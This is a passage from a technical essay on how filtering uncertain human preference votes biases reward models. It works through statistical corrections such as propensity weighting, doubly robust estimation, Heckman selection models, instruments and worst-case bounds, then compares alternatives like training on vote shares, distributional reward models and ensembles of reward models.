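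Small errors in a small propensity change the estimate a lot. If the analyst used 0.10 instead of 0.068 for votes for B, the estimate would be 81%, and with 0.05 it would be 68%. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes setting accurate propensities as a major unsolved problem in recommender systems, where researchers often just assume that propensities follow an item's popularity.

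Even with perfect propensities, the estimate is noisy. On average, fewer than two of the 100 contested prompts survive with a unanimous vote for B, and weighting turns the three votes on each into 44. If one such prompt survives among 42, the estimate is 84%, and if three do, it is 62%. Reversing the unanimity formula on the same data gives estimates that vary less, 78% and 70%, because it relies on a stronger assumption about how the votes arose. Both methods estimate 100% if no prompt survives with a vote for B, which has a 17% chance of happening.

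Analysts often cap large weights to reduce this noise, but capping brings back some of the bias. In this example, capping the weights at 10 would have the same effect as using a propensity of 0.10, so the estimate would again be 81%.

Reweighting cannot help when the propensity is zero, because there are no votes left to weight. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), which is about fair decision-making, draws on earlier work showing that learning from selective labels requires some randomness in the decisions. A preference filter could add this by randomly keeping 10% of the votes it would otherwise reject and counting each of those ten times.

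### Adding a prediction for what is missing

Doubly robust estimation combines weights with a model's predictions. It needs the prompts and answers of all the pairs, including the dropped ones, but only the kept labels:

estimate = average over all pairs of [m + (kept / e) × (label − m)]

Here m is the predicted probability that A wins, e is the estimated probability of keeping the pair, "kept" is 1 or 0, and the label is 1 if A won. The first term fills in every pair with a prediction. The second uses the kept labels to measure how wrong the predictions are, and corrects for it. If the filter ignores the label, the average error for pairs of the same kind is

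error = (m − true support) × (1 − true keep probability / e)

The error disappears if either the prediction m or the keep probability e is correct, so statisticians call the method doubly robust. Suppose a label-free filter keeps half of the contested pairs. If m is 90% and e is 0.4, both wrong, the estimate is 70%. Correcting either one gives the true value, 74%.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on language models that stand in for consumers in surveys, tested this in simulations with answers missing at random (MAR). The average error was at most 0.003 when at least one of the two models was right, and 0.06 when both were wrong. The margins of error were less robust to wrong models. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.6% of the time when only the keep probabilities were wrong, and 81.3% when both models were wrong.

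Frauen and colleagues use this kind of correction to rank language models from incomplete human votes. An AI judge can supply the predictions, and the human labels correct the judge's errors.

A label-dependent filter removes this protection. The kept labels on contested prompts average 95.8% for A, so if e is the overall keep rate of 42%, the estimate becomes m + (95.8% − m), which equals 95.8% for every m. Even if the analyst started with the correct prediction of 74%, the correction term would move the estimate to 95.8%.

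Using separate keep probabilities for votes for A and votes for B solves this problem, but those probabilities then have to be right, because a good prediction can no longer compensate for wrong ones. The predictions may be poor anyway, since reward models often predict a clear preference where people are split. Zhang and colleagues found this even in models trained on every rater's labels.

Some alignment methods are also called doubly robust but protect against other errors. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to those of the reference policy that wrote the training answers. Its formula has the same two parts, but the weight is the new policy's probability of writing an answer divided by the reference policy's. In large samples, the estimate is right if either the preference model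 or the reference policy is correct. The proof assumes that the recorded preferences are a fair sample, so the guarantee doesn't hold if a filter has deleted some of them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers a related problem, in which developers combine human labels with labels from an AI whose preferences differ from people's.

### Modeling the filter's decision

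Economists faced a similar problem when they studied women's wages. A woman's wage is on record only if she works, and in the model that Heckman used, she works only if the wage she could earn exceeds the lowest wage she would accept. The women with recorded wages are therefore not a random sample. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed how to correct for this with ordinary regression. The model has two equations:

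selection: a case is kept if w·γ + u > 0

outcome: y = x·β + ε, seen only if the case is kept

The variables in w predict whether a case is kept, and those in x predict its outcome. The errors u and ε stand for everything the data don't record, and they follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, the kept cases give the right β. Otherwise, the average outcome among kept cases includes an extra term:

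average y among kept cases = x·β + ρσ × λ(w·γ)

where σ is the spread of ε and λ is the normal density divided by the cumulative normal probability. The correction takes two steps. The analyst first fits the selection equation to all cases, kept and dropped, and uses it to calculate λ for each kept case. The analyst then adds λ to the outcome regression as an extra variable, so that β no longer absorbs its effect.

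Computer scientists have adopted the idea. *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* (2011) uses the selection equation to predict which examples have labels. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) applies it to search results, where users can click only on documents the system showed them.

Preference labels need a different version because each vote is either for A or for B. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) notes that most econometric work on selection concerns continuous outcomes. Van de Ven and Van Praag published a version for yes-or-no outcomes in 1981, and Stata's *heckprobit* command fits it. The rater chooses A if x·β + ε is above zero, and the analyst fits this equation together with the selection equation.

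The contested prompts show why the model needs additional information. The analyst observes that 42% of the prompts survived and that 95.8% of the survivors favor A. But the model has three unknowns: the keep rate, the true support for A and ρ. If ρ is 0, true support is 95.8%. If ρ is about 0.74, true support is 74% (the similarity between these two numbers is a coincidence). Both answers fit the observed figures equally well.

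To choose between them, the analyst needs a variable that affects whether a pair is kept but not which answer people prefer. Topic and length won't work because they probably affect both, but a randomized threshold would. Suppose the developer picks half of the contested prompts at random and requires only two raters to agree instead of three. The looser rule keeps 61.5% of its prompts, and A is preferred in 89.0% of those. The stricter rule keeps 42.3%, and A is preferred in 95.8%. Since A's share falls as more prompts are kept, the filter must favor A, and the analyst can use the model to extrapolate to A's share if every prompt were kept.

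Fitting the yes-or-no model to these figures gives an estimate of about 65%, which is much closer to 74% than the uncorrected figure is. The model overcorrects, and would do so even with more data, because unanimous voting doesn't produce the normally distributed errors it assumes.

Similar corrections in opinion surveys have had very different effects across questions. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) assumed that 65% of people had not responded. The correction was large for life satisfaction and modest for views of the national economy, where the estimated correlation between responding and the answer was 0.14. For the death penalty and the importance of abortion, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People can disagree sharply about a subject without one side being less willing to answer. This is no reassurance about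 a label-dependent filter, because it drops examples based on the answer itself.

### Accepting a range

If ρ could take any value, the selection model could fit the data with any support for A between 41% and 98%. The economist Charles Manski's worst-case bounds give the same range without assuming a selection model. Of the labels on contested prompts, 40.5% favor A and survive filtering, 1.8% favor B and survive, and 57.7% are missing. Support for A would be 40.5% if every missing label favored B and 98.2% if every missing label favored A.

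These bounds are valid, but they're too wide to show which answer most people prefer. Knowing the filter's rule narrows them a lot. A three-rater unanimity filter drops only panels that split two to one, so A received either one or two of the three votes on each dropped prompt. Support for A must therefore be between 60% and 79%. This range establishes that A has a majority, without assuming that votes are independent or propensities are known.

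The analyst still has to know how many prompts of each kind the filter dropped, and a public release may not include those counts. Publishing them would take a developer very little effort.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared how liberal or conservative language models' survey answers were when the models saw liberal and conservative biographies. Some models failed to give usable answers, so the study used worst-case bounds to check its finding. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the worst-case range for the difference ran from −0.045 to 1.146. Nearly all of that range is positive, but it includes values below zero, so the missing answers could in principle have reversed the result.

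### Comparing strict and lenient filters

Chen and colleagues use differences between decision-makers to recover missing outcomes. If courts assign defendants to judges at random, a defendant whom one judge detained might have gone free under a more lenient judge, which would have revealed the outcome. Economists call the judge an instrumental variable because the judge affects which outcomes are visible but is unrelated to what those outcomes would be.

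For preference data, the instrument could be a randomized threshold. Their formula becomes

P(A wins | x) = Cov(kept and A wins, threshold | x) / Cov(kept, threshold | x)

where Cov is covariance and x stands for the recorded features of the prompt and answers. With two thresholds, the right-hand side is simply the increase in the share of pairs kept with a label for A, divided by the increase in the share of pairs kept. In the example with panels of two and three, the looser rule raises the share kept with a label for A from 40.5% to 54.8%, and the share kept overall from 42.3% to 61.5%. The first increase is 74% of the second, which is the right answer, and the calculation doesn't require normally distributed errors.

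Chen and colleagues' method depends on the contested prompts all being alike. Its key assumption is that, among cases with the same recorded features, the threshold's effect on whether a case is kept is uncorrelated with the probability of each outcome. But loosening an uncertainty filter mainly admits contested pairs, which have the lowest support for the majority answer.

In the earlier mixture, support for A is 90% on half of the prompts and 58% on the other half. Loosening the rule raises the share kept by 9 percentage points on the first half and 24 points on the second. The more divided prompts therefore get most of the weight, and the estimate is 67% instead of 74%. Recording features that distinguish the two halves would solve the problem, but a developer who could measure that well how contested the prompts are would have less need for the correction.

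The method can fail completely when the filter checks each label against a model's prediction. In the pet case, suppose a reward model gives the objection a 75% chance of winning, and the filter randomly uses a threshold of either 20% or 50%. The 50% threshold keeps only the three votes for the objection, and the 20% threshold keeps all four votes. The only vote added by loosening the filter favors the list, so the formula estimates that nobody supports the objection. The method assumes that, once all relevant features are taken into account, the outcome has no further influence on the decision. That is reasonable for a judge, who can't know whether a defendant will return, but a label-dependent filter uses the vote itself to decide what to keep. The developer wouldn't need the formula in this case, because the 20% threshold keeps every vote.

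Chen and colleagues call their key assumption "very strong" and also derive a range that doesn't require it. The analyst calculates worst-case bounds under each threshold and keeps only the values that lie within all of them. For the panels of two and three, the bounds are 55% to 93%.

They tested both approaches on 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers with different standards and hid the outcomes of the loans those officers would have rejected. Classifiers trained with the range predicted repayment better than those trained with the exact formula, even when the formula's key assumption held. This is probably because the formula divides by a quantity that is hard to estimate. Weighting by the recorded features did about as well as no correction, because the simulated officers also relied on information missing from the records.

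Raters do not work as the instrument, even though developers often assign them to prompts at random and the filter keeps more of some raters' votes than of others'. Unlike a judge, who only decides whether an outcome becomes visible, a rater supplies the outcome. On the contested prompts, the unanimity filter keeps 50% of majority raters' votes and 12% of minority raters' votes. Applying the formula to these two groups gives an estimate of 114% support for A, which is impossible.

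*BA-DPO* (2026) instead estimates each rater's biases. The data can reveal how raters differ but not a bias they all share, and someone still has to decide which influences count as bias and which as legitimate preference. Quality reviewers who decide whether to discard a comparison but don't vote on it would be better instruments, provided the developer assigns them at random.

### Contraction and expert agreement

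Differences in leniency can also help a developer choose between filters. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a technique that uses the most lenient judge's cases to test whether an algorithm would make better decisions than a stricter judge.

Suppose a lenient reviewer keeps 80 of every 100 comparisons and a strict reviewer keeps 60. To test an automatic filter against the strict reviewer, the developer applies it to the lenient reviewer's 80 and removes the 20 it ranks lowest. The better method is the one that leaves fewer mistaken labels in its set of 60. Counting them requires a way to tell that a label is wrong, so the test suits mathematics questions better than contested ones. The test also can't evaluate a filter that would keep more than 80%, and it provides no evidence about the 20 comparisons the lenient reviewer dropped.

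De-Arteaga and colleagues fill gaps in the data with the experts' shared judgment, using their model of which hotline calls staff would investigate. When the model gives a call less than a 5% chance of being investigated, the method records the staff's judgment as the outcome. Weighting can then correct the remaining imbalance. In the partly simulated data, which were built so that the staff were right, the method fixed the predictions for the calls staff had set aside. In the real data, it made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because staff were rarely that confident about setting a call aside.

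De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) extend the idea to records with only one expert per case in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. A confident prediction might reflect agreement among many experts or the habits of one who handled most of the similar cases. To tell these apart, the researchers estimate how much the prediction would change if each expert's decisions counted slightly more, and they trust it only if no small group of experts dominates. A developer with one vote per comparison could use the same check to find topics on which the apparent consensus comes from a few prolific raters.

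The method assumes that consistent experts are correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that consistent experts may instead share a bias, and that the observed data can't distinguish the two cases. An uncertainty filter makes this problem worse because it makes the remaining labels more consistent. After the unanimity filter, A has 95.8% of the labels on contested prompts, enough to pass a 95% test for consensus. If a developer then labeled every dropped prompt A, estimated support for A would rise to 98%, the top of the worst-case range.

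### A reward model for silent users

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) is the closest attempt to build such corrections into reward modeling. It uses actions such as copying an answer, from users who give no explicit feedback. A copied answer was presumably useful, but an uncopied one may have been bad, or the user may have liked it and had no reason to copy it. People often copy answers to factual questions and rarely copy casual conversation.

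Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a copy occurs only if the user is satisfied and is also inclined to act. It trains one network to predict satisfaction and another to predict action. Suppose these networks give an answer a 60% chance of satisfying the user and the user a 30% chance of acting. The probability of a copy is 18%. If no copy occurs, the chance that the user was satisfied anyway is

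(0.6 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.18) = 51%

ImplicitRM therefore trains on the uncopied answer as if it were 51% good, whereas a naive method would count it as bad. It then updates both networks and recalculates the probabilities.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in true preferences that each reward model explained, with 1 being perfect.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
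| Treat every uncopied answer as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The two standard corrections did little better than no correction, and on some datasets they did worse. Wang and colleagues say that these methods need explicit negative labels, and that treating uncopied answers as negative introduced errors. ImplicitRM's lead over its best competitor is small, and on two of the three datasets another method had a lower average absolute error. Removing one half of ImplicitRM reduced its R² on PKU-SafeRLHF to 0.65, and removing the other reduced it to 0.68, but the paper's text and table differ on which removal produced which score.

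The gains carried over to policies trained with the reward models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, when trained with the ImplicitRM reward model, and 0.84 when trained with the one from the naive method. Another language model judged the answers.

These experiments simulated silent users. The team took datasets with explicit scores, set the probability that a user would act on each example based on its true preference, and hid labels accordingly. They could then check the results against the true preferences, but real users' reasons for not copying an answer may be harder to model.

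The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased also requires its estimated probabilities to be correct, and copying data alone can't establish that. A copy rate of 18% could come from a satisfaction rate of 60% and an action rate of 30%, from 90% and 20%, or from 30% and 60%. Which pair the method estimates must depend on something else, such as how the networks generalize across similar answers. Correcting an uncertainty filter should be easier in this respect, because the developer wrote the filter and can work out or record how it treats each vote.

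Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these corrections on preference data filtered by uncertainty. MultiPref already has four votes on each pair, so researchers could run such a test without collecting new labels. They could apply a unanimity filter, correct the surviving labels with each method, and compare the results with the votes they had hidden. They would also learn how far real votes depart from the independence that the simplest correction requires.

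## What can be done instead of dropping uncertain comparisons?

Developers who keep the uncertain votes don't have to reconstruct them later, but they still have to decide how those votes should affect training. The main options differ in how they handle contested pairs.

| Alternative | What happens to a contested pair | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on every vote | The reward gap shrinks to match the split | Mixed results on preference data | Several votes per pair |
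| Distributional reward model | The model predicts a wide spread of opinion | Weak detection of disagreement | More complex training |
| Sort votes before filtering | Stable votes stay and unstable ones go | No test on a reward model | Repeated questions |
| Quotas or randomized thresholds | Some pairs of every kind stay | Tests in related fields | Some noise stays |
| More raters | The vote share becomes more precise | A test on group averages | Raters' pay |
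| Several reward models | Different models prefer different answers | Closer match to vote shares | Training and running each model |
| Abstaining aggregation | The ranking leaves the pair unordered | A test on toxicity labels | Many votes per item |

### Training on every vote

The simplest alternative treats each vote as a separate training example. Equivalently, a developer can train on s, the share of votes for A:

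loss = −s · log σ(gap) − (1 − s) · log σ(−gap)

This is the average loss over the individual votes. It is lowest when σ(gap) equals s, so the best gap in the pet case is still ln 3. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that vote shares are the correct training target whenever people systematically disagree, because they estimate the range of human answers far better than any single vote.

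With few raters, though, vote shares are rough estimates. Three raters can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compares training on vote shares with training on individual votes, using images that many people had labeled. Individual votes worked better with only a few votes per image, and the two approaches did equally well with the full set. Randomly drawing one vote per image for each pass through the data has the same expected loss as using shares, so the difference must come from how training proceeds.

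The evidence on whether vote shares work better than majority labels for preference data is mixed. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Llama reward models on each. After training on MultiPref, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 71.7% on the benchmark RewardBench with vote shares and 75.9% with majority labels. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it scored 59.3% with vote shares and 57.1% with majority labels. With HelpSteer3 as the training data, vote shares did better on both benchmarks. Majority labels tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate, and policies trained against the majority-label model soon got worse as they learned to exploit its errors.

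Keeping every vote also makes a reward model less confident about pairs that raters agree on. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on MultiPref's majority labels, it gave the preferred answer in such pairs an average 79% chance of winning. Training on all the votes lowered this to 67%.

Training on every vote preserves the strength of the majority, but a single score per answer still can't show why the gap between two answers' scores is small. With a small β, the policy will also nearly always give the higher-scoring answer, so users may never see the minority's answer.

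### Predicting a spread of opinion

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed this in *Distributional Preference Learning* to deal with hidden context, meaning anything that affects the votes but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity. They also prove the Borda-count result described earlier.

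They tested the idea on Anthropic data in which some comparisons rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which was which for the model. The predicted spreads showed where the two goals conflicted. Penalizing answers with a wide spread also made the reward model much less likely to give a higher score to answers produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

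Zhang and colleagues extended the approach by training a model to predict a mean and a spread for each answer's score. The difference between two answers' scores then has a bell-shaped distribution. A difference within 0.5 points of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Suppose A's mean is 0.5 points above B's. If each answer has a spread of 0.3, the model predicts that about 98% of raters will call a tie or slightly prefer A. If each spread is 1, it predicts that 24% will significantly prefer A and 8% will significantly prefer B.

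The table shows how often each model predicted raters' preferences and how well it distinguished sharply diverging pairs from agreed ones. The second measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
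|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, Zhang and colleagues' method | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Predicted share of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Zhang and colleagues' standard models had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.49 for detecting diverging pairs. Their distributional models reached 0.58 to 0.65 with similar accuracy, which is still weak detection. If the divisiveness scores follow bell curves, a model with an AUROC of 0.65 would have to flag about 29% of the other pairs to catch half of the diverging ones. In HelpSteer2, where 15% of pairs diverge sharply, more than three-quarters of the flagged pairs would be false alarms. But once trained, the model can score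 new pairs without needing several votes on each.

The predicted spreads are also hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't show how large the spreads are, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves the predicted votes unchanged. They solve this by adding two quality thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "good". Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1. If 84% of people would put an answer above the lower threshold and 16% above the higher one, the answer's mean is 0 and its spread is 1. If the figures were 69% and 31%, the mean would still be 0 but the spread would be 2.

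For models trained on MultiPref, adding this information raised RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to as much as 82.1%. However, the threshold labels came from existing reward models and AI judges, so some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model's judgments.

A single bell curve also can't represent two opposing groups of raters, because it has only one peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead gradually turns random noise into a possible score for an answer. Repeating this many times produces a distribution that can have several peaks. Distributions with multiple peaks became more common as human raters disagreed more.

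How developers use the spread matters as much as how well they estimate it. Fang and colleagues tested a cautious approach that ranks answers by a low point in the predicted range instead of by the mean. Suppose one answer has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, and a blander one has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. The 10th percentile is −0.28 for the first and 0.12 for the second, so ranking by it favors the blander answer, which fewer people dislike. Filtering may cause the same drift toward easy agreement. Fang and colleagues found that their approach improved the selected answers, but they measured this with another reward model that gives each answer a single score.

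### Removing only the unstable votes

Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing whether raters have stable preferences before deciding which votes to discard. A developer can repeat some comparisons to identify people who answer at random, then remove their votes and keep those from people who consistently disagree with the majority.

The test needs a fair number of repeats. A rater who chooses at random will match their own earlier answer half the time, while a careful rater who chooses their preferred answer 90% of the time will match it 82% of the time. With 20 repeated comparisons and a pass mark of 14 matches, about 95% of the careful raters and 6% of the random ones would pass. With ten repeats and a pass mark of eight, a quarter of the careful raters would fail.

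A rater can be careless about greetings but certain about religion, so it is safer to repeat comparisons within each topic and remove a rater's votes only on the topics where their answers are inconsistent. This takes more repeats, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that testing everything would be expensive. They suggest repeating a small subset of items, though they don't know how small the subset can be and still improve the data.

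Asking raters the same question again also can't reveal that they understand it differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. Interviewing raters or rewriting the instructions would address this better than a filter.

### Filtering within topics and adding raters

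If developers must shrink a dataset, they can set a quota for each topic so that no topic disappears. But quotas don't correct the bias from a filter that selects comparisons by their votes. In the earlier safety-warnings example, using quotas to restore the mix of topics while still requiring unanimous votes would lower support for warnings from 49% to 28%. The selection within each topic therefore has to ignore the labels, for example by using the absolute reward gap.

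A randomized threshold gives every kind of comparison some chance of being kept. The earlier scheme, which keeps a random tenth of the rejected votes and counts each one ten times, doesn't systematically favor either side. But when 100 votes represent 1,000, the estimate is only as precise as one from 100 votes.

Mehrotra and colleagues use the same principle when deciding which labels to collect. Their method favors hard-to-predict groups but gives every item some chance of selection, and it weights the results accordingly. In their test on offensive comments, people aged 50 and over supplied an average of 25.8 ratings instead of 21.6. The error for that group fell from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but the average error across age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0 points. On a fixed budget, extra ratings from one group mean fewer from others. The method estimates group averages, and they did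 not use it to train a reward model.

Developers with a larger budget can send uncertain pairs to more raters, but the way they combine the votes can bias the result. On the contested prompts where 74% of raters prefer A, three raters will all agree 42% of the time. If the developer sends only the split pairs to five more raters, then trains on each pair's vote share and gives every pair equal weight, average support for A will be 80%, because pairs that were unanimous by chance get no extra votes. Counting each vote once gives the correct 74%, although contested prompts then make up more of the data. A developer who chooses the topics for extra raters before seeing any votes can give pairs equal weight without this bias.

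Extra votes are expensive. In MultiPref, where raters diverged on 39% of pairs, adding five raters to each of those pairs would increase the total number of votes by about half. Raters could instead state a probability or a strength of preference, so that each answer carries more information. How to combine such reports fairly and efficiently is an active research topic, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026).

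### Training several reward models

Another option is to train several reward models that can rank the same responses differently. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) aim for a set in which the share of models that rank one response above another matches the share of raters who do. In the pet case, a set of four equally weighted models would match the votes if three ranked the objection higher and one ranked the list higher. The team trains the models one at a time, fitting each to the error left by those before it.

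On all four datasets tested, two to four such models matched the votes better than any single model that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The comparison is based only on which answer each model ranks higher. A single Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares could also predict 75% support for the objection, but a policy trained on it might still object every time.

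The method doesn't require data on who cast each vote, but without that data it can't recover the real groups of raters, since many different populations could have produced the same votes. One model in the set might combine one group's views on pets with another group's views on politics. Each additional model also requires more training, and a developer has to run several policies to show users a range of answers.

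If a dataset identifies its raters, a developer can tailor rewards to them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers a hidden user type instead of relying on demographic labels. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a small set of shared reward functions and gives each rater a personal mix of them. These personal reward models then become candidates for a jury.

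Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, built separate models for seven countries in PRISM, including Chile, Israel and Mexico. They began with a "global" reward model trained on general preference data, and kept only the comparisons where a country's raters disagreed with it. This reverses the usual filter, which would drop those comparisons.

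On its own, the reversed filter lowered average accuracy on the countries' held-out preferences to 46.9%, compared with 62.1% for training on all of a country's comparisons. The models were right more often where a country differed from the global model, but they also went against global preferences that the country shared. To prevent this, Oh and colleagues gave less weight to the strongest disagreements. In the simplest version, a comparison has a weight of 0.67 if the global model gives the country's choice a 40% chance of winning, but only 0.05 if that chance is 5%.

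With these weights and a looser filter, accuracy rose to 63.4%. In a separate test with the same weighting, training on the filtered comparisons gave 63.7% accuracy, while random subsets of the same size gave 60.3%, so the choice of comparisons mattered. With a newer starting model, Tülu 3, the best version scored 63.0%, using all of a country's comparisons scored 62.9%, and the filtered versions did worse than both. The weights also limit what the method can preserve, because the more a country's raters differ from the global model, the less their votes count.

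### Leaving some answers unranked

Aggregation rules usually force a complete ranking. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, Mc Tavish and Ustun, 2025) instead sorts items into tiers and compares only items in different tiers. The developer sets the largest share of people who may disagree with any comparison. At 0%, the ranking contains only unanimous comparisons. At 25%, it would place the pet objection above the list, since only one rater in four disagrees.

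The rule can be very cautious when there are more than two answers. In the earlier example with three answers, 60% of raters ranked the refusal first and 40% ranked it last, but everyone preferred the partial answer to the full one. Putting either of those answers in a different tier from the refusal would overrule at least 40% of raters. If the rule may only overrule a smaller share than that, it puts all three answers in the same tier. If it may overrule 40%, it returns the majority's complete ranking.

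Kadekodi and colleagues tested the method on DICES, using five raters to create labels for training a toxicity classifier. Their labels had an average error of 28.2% against those five raters' judgments, compared with 37.8% for majority labels. The classifier trained on them also matched the other 118 raters better than the alternatives did. Part of the advantage may come from the labels having several tiers, since a majority label only records whether a conversation is toxic.

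The method needs many votes per item. If most people have rated only a few items, everything may fall into one tier. If a developer trains only on comparisons between tiers, abstaining becomes another uncertainty filter. At a limit of 0%, it drops every pair that a unanimity filter would. To avoid this, the developer has to keep the unordered pairs and decide how the model should handle them, for example by presenting both answers.

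### Which objections have answers?

The most practical objection to keeping more votes is that it brings back the noise that filters were meant to remove. Random votes that favor neither side shrink the reward gap between two answers, but they don't change which one people prefer on average. Asking people the same question more than once can identify many of these votes. Better experiments that compare deleting them with deleting votes at random could then settle whether removing them helps.

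One objection to using groups is that they are crude proxies for values. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a model for a whole country can hide the views of minorities within it. Methods such as Halpern and colleagues' partly answer this objection by avoiding group labels, but a developer without group information can't check whether a particular community's views are missing.

Some minority preferences are harmful, and a developer may have good reason not to reproduce them. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of reward models can exclude those furthest from the population's preferences and still match the votes fairly well. Oh and colleagues' weights have a similar purpose. But both methods measure how unusual a preference is, not how harmful. A small religious community's wish for respectful answers could be as unusual as another group's wish for abusive ones. A developer would have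 to judge the content of these preferences to tell them apart, because collecting more votes wouldn't show which one is harmful.

Another objection is that a single policy must still choose what to say. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one. A policy can offer more than one view, ask what the user wants or sample answers in proportion to the votes. Sampling works well for stories but badly for refusals, because a user can ask again. If the policy lists ways to discipline a pet in a quarter of its responses and refuses in the rest, a user who asks five times has a 76% chance of getting the list at least once. Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested subjects, though they warn that even neutral wording can be biased.

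The hardest objection is that even an accurate vote count may be the wrong thing to follow. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that when it mentions the grant, 80 of every 100 users lose one unit of benefit each and the other 20 gain ten each. The vote is four to one against mentioning it, but the total gain is 200 units and the total loss is only 80. Keeping every vote wouldn't change the result, because votes don't record how much each person has at stake.

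Asking people how much they care would provide some of that information, but would also give them a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even ordinary training can give raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses what it means to align a model with "the people" when their preferences differ. A developer could follow the majority, maximize the average benefit or protect those with the most to lose. Choosing among these rules is a moral judgment about how much each person's preferences should count.
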